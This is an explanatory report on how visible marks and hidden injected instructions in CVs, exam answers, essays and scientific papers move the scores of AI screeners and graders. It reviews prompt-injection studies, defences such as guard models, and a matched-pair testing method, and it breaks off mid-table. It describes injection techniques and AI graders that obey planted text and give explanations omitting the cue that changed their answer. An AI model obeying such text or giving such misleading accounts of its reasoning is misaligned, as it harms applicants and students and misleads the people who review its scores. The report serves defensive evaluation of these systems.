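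Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, answered 50 of 100 such questions correctly without a mark. When a misleading mark was added to those 50, it gave the endorsed wrong answer on 44. In 40 of those 44, its explanation didn't mention the mark.

Marks could also make this model more accurate. Across all 100 questions, a mark on the correct answer raised the number it got right from 50 to 91, and a mark on a wrong answer cut it to 4. An exam grader that behaved like this would look excellent in a trial where the students' ticks happened to be right, and its weakness would show only on scripts with ticks beside wrong answers.

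Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran the same test on three other open models and on a second task using photographs in which they recoloured an object. Each cell in the table covers only questions the model answered correctly without a mark, so the questions differ from cell to cell.

| Model | Coloured shapes: wrong answers that followed the mark | Of these, mark not mentioned | Recoloured photographs: wrong answers that followed the mark | Of these, mark not mentioned |
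|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 40 | 19 of 68 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 2 | 0 of 45 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 4 | 12 of 41 | 12 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 7 | 8 of 26 | 7 |

The headline figure of 44 out of 50 is near the top of a wide range. Qwen3.5-9B, a later model from the same developer as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the mark far less often on both tasks. All four models followed it less often on the photographs than on the shapes.

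The researchers also ran small tests on commercial models, but these combined the mark with a written suggestion of the same wrong answer. On the recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 0 of 48 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. On the shapes, GPT-6 Luna followed them in 12 of 34 cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15 of 36 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20 of 42. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed them in 19 of 22 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 19 of 21.

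These runs don't show how much the mark contributed. In the open models, the written suggestion sometimes accounted for most of the wrong answers. On the recoloured photographs, for example, adding it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers from 19 to 57 out of 68. But the commercial results show that one model can ignore a pair of cues on one task and follow them almost every time on another, so a vendor claiming that its model "resists visual manipulation" would need to name the task.

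An older experiment used marks that look more like those on a paper form. Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, turned multiple-choice questions into images and marked one option in advance. On general-knowledge questions, they filled in the bubble beside the option and coloured its text. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the marked option 30 to 45 percentage points more often than without the mark, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 50% when the mark was on option C. The rate at which LLaVA, an open model, chose the marked option changed by less than two percentage points.

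The design of the mark mattered as much as the choice of model. On questions about social situations, a light-blue highlight in a web-page layout made Claude Haiku choose the marked option 6 to 15 points more often. With a filled bubble and a yellow highlight, the increase was 42 to 65 points, and Claude Haiku chose the third option every time it was marked. The two versions differed in layout as well as colour, so the yellow may not be responsible. With the same questions and yellow highlights, GPT-4o-mini chose the marked option only 9 to 17 points more often.

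Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The result may also have an innocent explanation, since a filled bubble on a form normally records someone's choice and a model may treat it as the user's answer. This makes the experiment more relevant to exams and claim forms, where boxes and ticks record answers, than to CVs, where a highlighted job title doesn't answer any question the recruiter has asked.

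### Scores written on the page

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) tested whether printing a requested rating on a photograph changes the rating a model gives it. Six small open models rated the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 14 cities on a scale from 0 to 10. Each photograph also appeared in six altered versions, each with a line of large print across it asking for a different rating (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10).

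Every model's ratings moved towards the printed number. The average size of the change ranged from 0.6 points in Gemma-4-E4B to 2.4 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to give a score without first analysing the picture, it returned the printed number whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. A printed 8 raised its average rating by 3.4 points, and a printed 0 lowered it by 4.0. The printed numbers changed ratings 2.5 times as much as severely degrading the photographs did, so the disturbance to the picture can't explain the change. Asking the models to analyse the image step by step didn't remove the effect.

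The print was a written instruction, so models might have been obeying it. Shalankin therefore tried other versions on three of the models: a number labelled as a score, a number attributed to another person, and a number with no words at all. The other person's rating generally had the smallest effect, and the bare number had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. The score label contained no instruction but generally had the largest effect, larger than the written instruction's, so obedience can't be the whole explanation. The result resembles anchoring, a psychological effect in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

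Attribution to "another person" had a weak effect here, while attribution to the official answer key had a strong effect in Dessai's worksheets. These findings are consistent because an anonymous stranger has about as much authority as the peer reviewer, whose effect Dessai couldn't distinguish from zero.

A 3.4-point shift would be enormous in an exam, but the visual appeal of a street has no correct score, so a model has little to base a rating on apart from the number. A marking scheme that awards two points for a formula and one for the unit leaves much less room for the number to affect the score. The experiment is a better guide to tasks such as rating an essay's style or an applicant's "cultural fit" than to checking a calculation.

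### Boxes, colours and bold type

Many visible marks draw attention without endorsing anything. The main test of such marks on models that give scores is *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), in which Hwang, Lee and colleagues asked eight models how well AI-generated pictures matched their prompts, then altered the pictures without improving the match.

Drawing boxes around the objects in indoor scenes raised the average score GPT-4o gave those pictures from 1.14 to 2.05. Boxes raised its average for illustrations only from 1.09 to 1.16, and they changed GPT-4.1-mini's averages by between −8% and +7%, depending on the subject. A "Reference Image" label, which falsely suggests that the picture is the standard for comparison, raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's averages by 7% to 37% but slightly lowered GPT-4o's in all five groups of pictures.

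A plain black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's averages by 2% to 17%, although a border contains no claim and marks no particular passage. Some of the effect of a highlight or stamp may likewise come simply from changing how the page looks. When Hwang and colleagues told the model to disregard superficial changes, the border's average effect fell only from 10.4% to 10.1%.

Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text colour in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*. They made images of 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, and asked four open models whether each was positive, neutral or negative, scoring the answers as +1, 0 and −1. Then they coloured either the positive or the negative words and measured how far the average score moved from its value for all-black text.

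The average for Qwen2-VL-7B rose by up to 0.42 with positive words in green or blue, and fell by up to 0.48 with negative words in red. A rise of 0.42 is equivalent to 42 of the 100 sentences each moving up one category. The largest shifts for IDEFICS2-8B were +0.16 and −0.36, and the two LLaVA models never shifted by more than 0.06. These are the most extreme results from 36 combinations of colour, intensity and word type, so a colour picked at random would usually have a smaller effect.

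The effect of colour changed in longer texts that put all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL-7B had been the most colour-sensitive model on short sentences, but its output now matched the second half of the text every time, whatever the colours. IDEFICS2-8B became more sensitive, with the gap between its most positive and most negative colour conditions widening from 0.52 to 0.78. A CV is long and structured, so it is closer to these texts than to the short sentences, and the results don't show that length generally protects a screener.

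Bold and italic type may matter less, which is good because many applicants put their job titles in bold without meaning to influence anything. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 15 models a line of text and asked them to pick its style from four options. The models were right 23% to 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and mostly answered "regular" whatever the true style. But 13 of the 15 identified the text's colour with 89% to 100% accuracy.

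However, a feature may still affect a model that can't name it. The models in that study were also poor at judging font size, with the best reaching 52%, yet when Lim and Lee doubled the size of one answer option, GPT-4o-mini assigned that option a higher probability. The two results don't conflict, because picking out the larger of several options on a page is easier than naming a size. But they suggest caution about treating bold type as harmless in an untested screener.

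### Explanations that omit the mark

Many screeners write a reason for each score, but a reviewer can't always rely on that reason to mention a suspicious tick. The 40 silent errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B are one example, and other studies suggest the same problem.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. They added cues favouring one object, either in the text of the question or in the image, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the cue when it had changed the answer. Models mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and almost never mentioned a thicker box around one object. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, mentioned cues more often than the other models,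 whose rate was close to zero.

The researchers suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it would sound reasonable, as it would for a written hint but not for the thickness of a line. If so, explanations are least likely to mention the marks that a human reviewer would most want to know about. Some explanations also reasoned towards the correct answer and then abruptly switched to the one the cue favoured. Such a switch could serve as a warning sign, but it was less common when the cue was visual.

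The same omission occurs with text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled written answers with a supposed source. The models ranked answers labelled as an expert's highest, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's, with those labelled as an AI's or as of unknown origin lower still. Their written reasons hardly ever mentioned the labels, so an auditor who read only the reasons would conclude that the labels had no influence.

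A model can also be misled by a mark that its explanation mentions. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a misleading written suggestion to the misleading mark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors fell from 40 to 6 out of 50, but its total errors rose from 44 to 49. In 35 of the 49, the explanation mentioned the written suggestion but not the mark. On 40 of the questions about shapes, a prompt asking the model to set out its evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced silent errors from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39. Only a comparison of the scores with and without the mark can show whether it had an effect.

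### When a mark is likely to matter

A highlight can't influence a screener that reads only extracted text, because extraction removes it. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), which examined how software prepares company documents for AI systems, shows that important information can be lost this way. Deliberate red text or a highlight appeared in 32.8% of the documents, and in policy documents such marks can single out the most important requirements. The wording alone was a poor substitute for the marks. A classifier that saw only the words scored 0.66 at telling marked requirements from unmarked ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In a company policy, a highlight is information from someone entitled to set priorities, whereas on a CV it comes from the applicant, who stands to benefit.

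Even a model that receives the page image may make little use of it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had models choose the better of two written answers to a question about a picture, with and then without the picture. Without it, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one set of questions and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. The models mostly went by which answer sounded more informative. A screener that receives a CV both as text and as an image might rely on the text in the same way, which would weaken the effect of any visible mark. But a scanned exam script has no text layer, so a model grading it has to use the image.

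Marks may sway a model more when the right answer is unclear or the task is hard. Some of the large shifts came from questions with no right answer, such as how appealing a street is. Others came from tasks that were hard for the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which followed the mark 44 times out of 50, had answered only half the original questions about shapes correctly. Grading research offers indirect support. When Perš and colleagues removed the lecturer's reference solution, their AI grader became less accurate and systematically too generous. They did not add ticks, but a grader without a fixed standard seems more likely to be swayed by a tick.

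A mark can also have a large effect on questions that the model mostly gets right. Without marks, Claude Haiku answered 76% of Lim and Lee's questions about social situations correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 73% of the general-knowledge questions correctly. Yet a mark on one option shifted their choices by up to 65 and 45 percentage points respectively. Difficult questions don't always produce a large effect. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on altered versions of familiar images, such as a well-known logo. Printing the familiar name on the images as a misleading cue lowered the models' average accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, from 17.1% to 12.6%, partly because they had so few correct answers to lose.

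A mark's apparent source also matters, as the official answer key showed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found a similar effect in online shopping, using badges in a text listing. A product that AI shopping agents would otherwise choose 10% of the time was chosen between 56% and 73% of the time with the platform's "Overall Pick" badge, and between 2% and 9% of the time with a "Sponsored" badge. Treating the two badges differently is sensible in a shop where the platform awards them and sellers can't add their own. On an application form, the applicant controls the whole page, so a stamp that reads "verified by admissions" deserves no more trust than a seller's advertisement, even though it looks like the platform's badge. A model can't tell the difference from the picture alone, and only the supposed issuer can confirm that the stamp is genuine.

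Poor legibility can increase the influence of whatever remains easy to read. In another part of their study, Ide and colleagues asked questions about short passages, printing one wrong but related word in black and making the surrounding text progressively fainter. The share of IDEFICS2-8B's answers that contained the wrong word rose from 24% with near-black text, when the word barely stood out, to 36% with very faint text. Fading therefore accounts for only about 12 points, and IDEFICS2-8B read the passages very badly in general. Still, similar contrast is common in scanned claims, where a dark, fresh stamp can sit on top of a pale photocopy.

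Qwen2-VL-7B, which could read the passages, gave the wrong word in only 4% to 6% of its answers at every level of fading. Yet coloured words in the short sentences had swayed it more than any other model. A model can therefore be susceptible to one kind of mark and resist another, so a screener that ignores coloured text in a trial might still be swayed by a stamp.

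## How far written instructions move a screener

Researchers have tested written instructions on real exam answers, essays and scientific papers, which are much closer to what screeners read than the quizzes and photographs used to test visible marks. The effects range from almost nothing to almost complete control of the score, depending mainly on the model. Many of the tests put the instruction directly into the model's input, so they measure whether a model obeys an instruction it receives but don't show how often a hidden line in an uploaded file reaches the model.

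### One injected CV among ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues gave a model an advert for an IT support job and ten invented CVs to rank. They then added one sentence to one of the CVs and asked the model to rank them again. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to prefer the candidate, and neither version mentioned any skill or qualification. They ran each comparison 100 times with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, shuffling the CVs each time.

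When all ten candidates had five years of experience, either sentence moved the injected CV up by about 4.1 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2. The average starting place in a list of ten is 5.5, so the injected CV usually finished first or second. With GPT-4o-mini, the sentence giving an order moved it up by 2.4 places and the sentence of praise by 0.6.

The last of these figures, an average gain of 0.6, looks odd because the paper also reports that praise improved the CV's place in only 7.4% of GPT-4o-mini's rankings. To produce that average, the CV would have had to jump from last place almost to first in those rankings. One of the two numbers may be wrong, but the effect looks weak by either one.

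The researchers also tested a mixed pool of ten candidates, five with ten years of experience and five with five. They conclude that injection is less effective on average in such a pool but can occasionally lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. "Occasionally" understates their results for DeepSeek-V3.2, where adding the order moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average. The five less experienced candidates can't start lower than eighth on average, so the injected CV typically finished first or second, ahead of people with twice the experience. With GPT-4o-mini, the order moved a less experienced candidate up 2.6 places, and praise didn't help.

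Years of experience was the only measure of quality in this experiment. Real CVs differ in many more ways, which could make a single sentence count for less. The model also received each CV as plain text, but a screener that sorts CVs into fields might drop the sentence. The experiment didn't test hidden keywords, which Zhang and colleagues found far more often than instructions.

### When several applicants inject

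Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more of the CVs in the pool of equal candidates, and the advantage shrank with each addition. With DeepSeek-V3.2, hardly any of the CVs with the sentence rose once about eight of the ten contained it.

Much of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose *k* of the ten CVs contain an instruction and the model always puts those *k* at the top. Their average place is (*k* + 1)/2, so their average gain is

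5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

The average gain for an applicant who injects instructions is 4.5 places when one of the ten applicants does so, 2.5 when five do, 1 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. The model obeys completely in every case, so the falling gain is not evidence that a model becomes harder to manipulate when many people try.

In the same calculation, honest applicants lose more as the practice spreads. When *k* rivals inject the instruction, a CV without it drops by *k*/2 places on average, which is half a place for one rival and four places for eight. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure these losses. If real screeners behaved this way, honest applicants would have a growing reason to copy the trick, even though it wouldn't put them ahead of others who use it.

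The gain disappears only where applicants compete for a fixed number of places. A screener that scores each CV separately against a pass mark could pass every injected CV, leaving the employer with a longer and worse shortlist. For now, the result for a single injected CV is more relevant, because about one CV in 1,400 in the hireEZ data contained a hidden instruction, and at that rate a pool of ten would almost never include two.

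### Three tests on student work

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers, starting in 2027 with the exam pupils take after ninth grade. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help mark the essays. The model scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. In a small additional experiment, the researchers added a blunt demand for top marks to the end of 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 mark them again. The marking prompt contained no warning about such text.

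The instruction raised marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 had given the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of nearly 18, so the average gain was roughly 70% of the nine or so points a typical essay had left to gain. It was more than twice the usual gap between GPT-4.1's marks and the average of two human markers, which was 2.94 points. Most essays didn't reach full marks, which may be because each of the nine criteria was marked in a separate request, so the model could follow the instruction on one criterion but not on the next.

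A much larger test found that newer models mostly resist such instructions. *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School report by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 considerably longer research papers. Each model scored the original of each paper out of ten, along with six versions containing an added instruction. The instruction was either a single sentence or a long, forceful paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each model graded each version ten times, which evens out most of the random variation between gradings.

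The instructions raised the scores GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The average rise across the three more capable models was 2.6 points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter in practice. But the long paragraph raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores for research papers by more than 10 points when it came at the beginning or in the middle, though it had no effect at the end.

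The more capable models mentioned the instructions they ignored in only 1.4% of gradings, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0.1%. A teacher reading their comments would rarely learn who had tried to manipulate the models.

Li, Filippov and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (June 2026). They used five models to grade 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They assumed that a student can't see the questions or the marking scheme in advance, so the same added text had to work on every question.

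They compared three kinds of text. The first was short handwritten instructions, such as a claim that the marking rules had changed. The second was an instruction that another AI model had rewritten repeatedly, using the grader's scores as feedback. Most students could not produce this kind of optimised attack. The third was a block of 32 invented grading examples in which every answer received full marks. A student would need no skill to paste in a block that somebody else had written, but it is far longer than the answer it accompanies.

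Across all models and methods, the added text raised the score 56.9% of the time. The handwritten instructions raised every score from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and between 84% and 91% of those from Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the set of questions. They raised fewer than 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, but the invented examples raised between 20% and 72%, so a model that rarely follows such instructions may still copy a false pattern. The optimised instructions mostly did worse than the handwritten ones. The researchers think this is because the attacking model received only a score, with no explanation of why an attempt had failed.

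### Warnings and guard models in grading

Li, Filippov and colleagues also tested two defences. One was a warning in the grading prompt, for example that the student's answer is untrusted and the model must not follow instructions in it. The warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, but they left most models vulnerable. Even with a warning, the handwritten instructions raised 54% of GPT-5-mini's scores, 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 95% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

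The other defence was a guard model, a separate model that checks each answer for manipulation before the grader sees it. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, caught 94% of the answers with handwritten instructions, 88% of those with optimised instructions and 78% of those with invented examples. A second guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the answers with handwritten instructions but only 7% of those with optimised instructions and 3% of those with invented examples, so an organisation that tested it only on familiar phrases would have overestimated how well it works.

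PIGuard caught nearly every handwritten instruction in the short answers but only about three-quarters of those in the essays. An instruction makes up a smaller part of a longer text, which may make it harder to detect.

With PIGuard in place, the handwritten instructions raised only 6% of GPT-5-mini's scores and 22% of Gemini 3 Flash's. These figures assume that every answer PIGuard catches receives the score it would have had without the added text. In practice, someone has to remove the text and regrade the answer, or mark it by hand.

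False alarms look rare in the test but would make up a larger share of flags in use. PIGuard's published accuracy implies that it flagged about 4 in every 1,000 honest answers. Half of the answers in that test contained handwritten instructions, so nearly all of its flags were correct. Nobody knows how common manipulation is among students. If it were 1%, about the rate in CVs, PIGuard would correctly flag about 94 out of 10,000 answers and wrongly flag about 37, so more than a quarter of the students it flagged would not have manipulated their answers.

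### Instructions in scientific papers

In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (2025), Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss took 484 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML and added an instruction in white text at the bottom of each first page, in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. They then gave the first 6,000 characters of each paper to Llama 3, an open model from 2024, which returned a score out of ten and a decision.

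An English instruction telling the model to reject the paper lowered the average score by 6.2 points. The Japanese version lowered it by 5.2, the Chinese by 4.2 and the Arabic by 0.05. With the English version, the decision became harsher for 99% of the papers. An author would want the opposite result, so the test shows how readily the model followed the instruction but not how much an author could gain.

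When the instruction was in Arabic, the average score hardly changed, but the decision changed for 37% of the papers, becoming harsher for about 20% and more lenient for about 17%. The researchers had set the model to give repeatable answers, so the added text changed these decisions even though the model didn't follow it. An auditor who counted every changed decision as successful manipulation would have greatly overestimated the instruction's effect. Llama 3 may be poor at following instructions in Arabic, or the software that extracted the text may have scrambled the right-to-left script. In either case, a different screener might still follow an instruction in Arabic.

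In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a demand for a positive review, the kind of instruction an author would use. They gave 12 models 898 papers submitted to two other machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The instruction was in the text layer but not visible on the page. Among the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many gained any points and how many reached 8, which they treated as good enough for acceptance.

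With Gemini 3 Flash, about 74% of these papers gained points, and between 63% and 69% reached 8, depending on the conference and year. With GPT-5.4, between 7% and 13% gained points and no more than 5% reached 8. The gap in how many papers reached 8 is partly due to how strict the models were to begin with. GPT-5.4 had scored around nine in ten papers or more below 8, so many of them probably started well short of it. Gemini 3 Flash had scored fewer than half below 8, and those papers were probably closer to 8. Strictness is a less convincing explanation for the gap in how many papers gained any points.

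### Results by model

The table lists the main results in order of the models' release. A range covers different sets of questions or different conferences.

| Model | Released | Test | Effect of the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Theocharopoulos and colleagues, papers | Average score fell by 6.2 out of 10 when told in English to reject |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Baxi and colleagues, equal CVs | Up 2.4 places out of ten with an order, 0.6 with praise |
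| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Wanjura and colleagues, student and research papers | Average score rose by nearly 20 percentage points |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Karjus and colleagues, essays | Average mark rose by 6.43 out of 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | Li, Filippov and colleagues, student answers | 64–99% of scores rose with handwritten instructions |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | Li, Xiong and colleagues, papers | 10–20% of scores rose; 7–8% reached 8 |
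| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Li, Xiong and colleagues, papers | 9–13% of scores rose; 0–8% reached 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Wanjura and colleagues, student and research papers | Almost none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Wanjura and colleagues, research papers | Over 10 percentage points in two of six versions |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Late 2025 | Baxi and colleagues, equal CVs | Up about 4.1 places out of ten |
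| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Li, Xiong and colleagues, papers | 73–74% of scores rose; 63–69% reached 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early 2026 | Li, Filippov and colleagues, student answers | Under 10% of scores rose with handwritten instructions, 20–72% with invented examples |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Li, Xiong and colleagues, papers | 7–13% of scores rose; 0–5% reached 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | Li, Xiong and colleagues, papers | 74–79% of scores rose; 63–71% reached 8 |

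Newer models are often more resistant, but not always. GPT-5.4 resisted far better than GPT-4o-mini, and the Claude models resisted blunt instructions in every test listed. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the table, was one of the easiest to move. It is also one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, so a vendor might choose it for reading thousands of CVs. A vendor who says only that its screener runs on Gemini or GPT therefore hasn't given enough detail to judge how resistant it is.

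Results from hiring in November 2026 are similarly mixed. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that three of four open-weight models often obeyed instructions in unprotected CVs. Separating the CV from the recruiter's instructions cut obedience from about 96% to below 6% at best, but failed with one model. The leading developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, and those models need to be tested on injected CVs and exams too.

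### Why the results conflict

The two results for GPT-5-mini show that the choice of model doesn't fully explain how far an instruction moves a score. The handwritten instructions raised most of its scores for student answers, but a hidden instruction raised at most a fifth of its scores for scientific papers. The instructions differed in wording and in the length of the surrounding document. In a further experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that wording mattered more than position or repetition. One wording almost completely controlled the outcome and others had much smaller effects, so a screener that resists one phrase may still be swayed by another.

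The effect of an instruction's position varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash responded most to an instruction at the end of a paper, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was not affected by instructions there but responded to those nearer the start. Checking only the first or last page would miss some instructions that influence a screener.

An instruction also has to reach the model. Llama 3 was given only the first 6,000 characters of each ICML paper, so an instruction on page ten would not have affected it. White text has no effect on a model that receives only page images.

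The effect also depends on whether the chatbot grades answers separately or together. In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) used 32 real exam answers and six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. When they submitted each answer in its own session, the hidden instruction achieved its target grade every time with every chatbot. When they submitted the whole class's answers together, an instruction asking for a top grade succeeded 9% to 63% of the time. The average gain from that instruction was 3.8 to 5.6 points out of 12 in separate sessions, but 0.4 to 2.0 points in a batch. The paper's discussion describes batch grading as amplifying the bias, but its own figures for answers with hidden instructions contradict this.

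Batch grading isn't a good defence, however. The chatbots became more lenient with everyone in a batch, and four of the six no longer failed any of the honest answers. Milani and colleagues had refined their wording in preliminary trials until the chatbots followed it reliably, so a student who can't test the wording first should expect a success rate below their 100%. Some of the manipulated grades were visibly at odds with the chatbot's own feedback. DeepSeek gave one answer 9 out of 12, a top grade, while describing it as critically underdeveloped and full of language errors.

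A second review stage may limit the damage if it never sees the instruction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI systems for reviewing scientific papers on manuscripts that contained hidden manipulation. For one system, AI Reviewer, the scores from a separate judging model changed only mildly. The researchers suggest this may be partly because AI Reviewer has a second-stage reviewer that doesn't receive the injected instruction. If the first-stage reviewer follows the instruction, it could still pass an inflated assessment to the second.

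Finally, the studies count success differently. Li, Filippov and colleagues counted any rise in the score, including rises that would have happened by chance on a second grading. Milani and colleagues required the answer to reach a target grade. This choice can affect how worrying a result looks. In the NeurIPS papers that Li, Xiong and colleagues tested, 22% of GPT-5.4-mini's low scores rose after the instruction, but none reached 8. An organisation with a fixed pass mark needs the flip rate at that mark. One that ranks people also needs to know about small score shifts, because a fraction of a point can change the ranking.

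*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses a stricter definition of success than any rise in score. An attack succeeds if the screener obeys it, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict improves to the most favourable category. But the screener in this test is a program that imitates a model and is designed to obey certain phrases. Every attack succeeded when the screener was unprotected, but this result reflects the program's design and is not a success rate for real models.

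### Recruiters' doubts and applicants' success stories

Recruiters tend to say that hidden instructions don't work. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) quotes Mike Peditto, a recruiter and author, who is confident that very few companies simply paste a CV into ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good. He adds that even if an AI is tricked into recommending a candidate, the recruiter can still read the CV and say no. The article also describes applicants who believe the trick worked, including a Reddit user who reported three interviews after three months without a reply, and a graduate who had spoken to the New York Times.

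Both sides can be describing their own experience accurately. An instruction leads to an interview only if the employer uses an AI screener, the text reaches the model, the model obeys it, the higher score changes whose CV gets read, and the recruiter is willing to interview the applicant after reading the CV. Where any of these conditions fails, the recruiter will not see applicants benefit from hidden instructions, but an applicant who sends out dozens of CVs may reach a few employers where they all hold.

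The success stories would exist even if the trick never worked. Suppose 10,000 applicants each have a steady 5% chance of an interview per application. Like the graduate, they each send 60 ordinary CVs and then 30 with an added line, but the line has no effect. By luck alone, about six of them would see a change at least as large as hers, with no more than one interview from the first batch and at least six from the second. Those six would have a success story to tell, unlike the thousands who noticed no change.

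The recruiters' evidence has a similar gap, because they know only about the hidden text they found, usually in the CVs of people they then rejected. If an instruction moved a qualified candidate from fortieth place to tenth and nobody noticed it, the recruiter would remember only a good applicant. Their stronger claim, that these instructions don't influence hiring software at all, also goes further than the experiments allow. Baxi and colleagues' prompt told the model to identify the key criteria in the advert and rank every candidate against them, and one added sentence still changed the order.

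An applicant could find out whether an altered CV gets more interviews only by choosing at random which employers receive it. Reliably detecting a rise in the interview rate from 5% to 10% takes more than 400 applications with each version of the CV. An employer can test its own system much faster by scoring matched pairs of CVs, with and without the alteration.

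## Testing a screener before relying on it

Matched pairs can show an organisation how its own screener responds to a mark, which published results for other systems can't. The test needs a few hundred old files, a copy of the live system and a spreadsheet. Before running the test, the organisation should decide how many changed decisions it will tolerate. According to *AI in recruitment* (2026), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, expects recruitment tools to reach defined accuracy thresholds before they process personal data.

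### Choosing the files

Real past applications are the best material, because they include the scans, templates and unusual fonts that the screener will have to handle. They also contain personal data, and the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report on its audits of companies that sell such tools, sets out what British law requires. Whoever runs the test needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a documented case that the test serves a legitimate interest. They should use no more information than the test needs, and tell candidates that their applications may be used for testing. If the test uses applications for a closed vacancy and runs in a separate copy of the system, it can't cause anyone to miss out on an interview.

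An employer without usable files can build test CVs from its own job adverts. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues used language models to write a CV with exactly the qualifications an advert required. They then made a weaker version by removing some of those qualifications and a stronger one by adding others that the advert preferred but did not require. These CVs have a known order of merit, and no model has seen them in training. But they are cleaner than real applications, so they are better used to supplement them than to replace them.

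Most of the sample should come from near the cut-off. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.5 screen 600 invented applications. In a single call, the model passed 192 of the 200 strong applications, 8 of the 200 borderline ones and none of the 200 weak ones. Manipulation can't change the result for a CV that would pass anyway, and it would have to add many points for a very weak one to pass. A sample made up mostly of clear cases would therefore produce few changed decisions and make almost any screener look safe. A smaller group should still come from further below the cut-off, because a blunt instruction in the Estonian experiment raised one essay's score by more than half the available marks.

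Choosing files by their old scores can make a mark seem more effective than it is. Scores vary from run to run, so some CVs that fell just below the cut-off last month were unlucky and would score higher today without any mark. The tester should therefore score the unmarked copy again in the same session as the marked one.

The flip rate near the cut-off also overstates the rate among all applicants. If 15% of applicants score in that range and 11% of their decisions flip, but no other decisions do, the overall rate is 1.65%, or 165 in 10,000 applicants.

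### Adding one mark at a time

To make a pair, the tester saves one copy of the file unmarked and another with one mark added, using the same software and settings for both. Saving a file again can rearrange its text, which alone may change a score. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, simulated layout and extraction faults reversed 47% of one small model's comparisons between candidates, while padding the CVs with redundant wording reversed 25%.

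If a copy contains both a tick and a stamp, nobody can tell which of them changed the score. Even a single mark can affect the score for several reasons, and control copies of the same file help to tell those reasons apart.

| Control copy | Example | What a change in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
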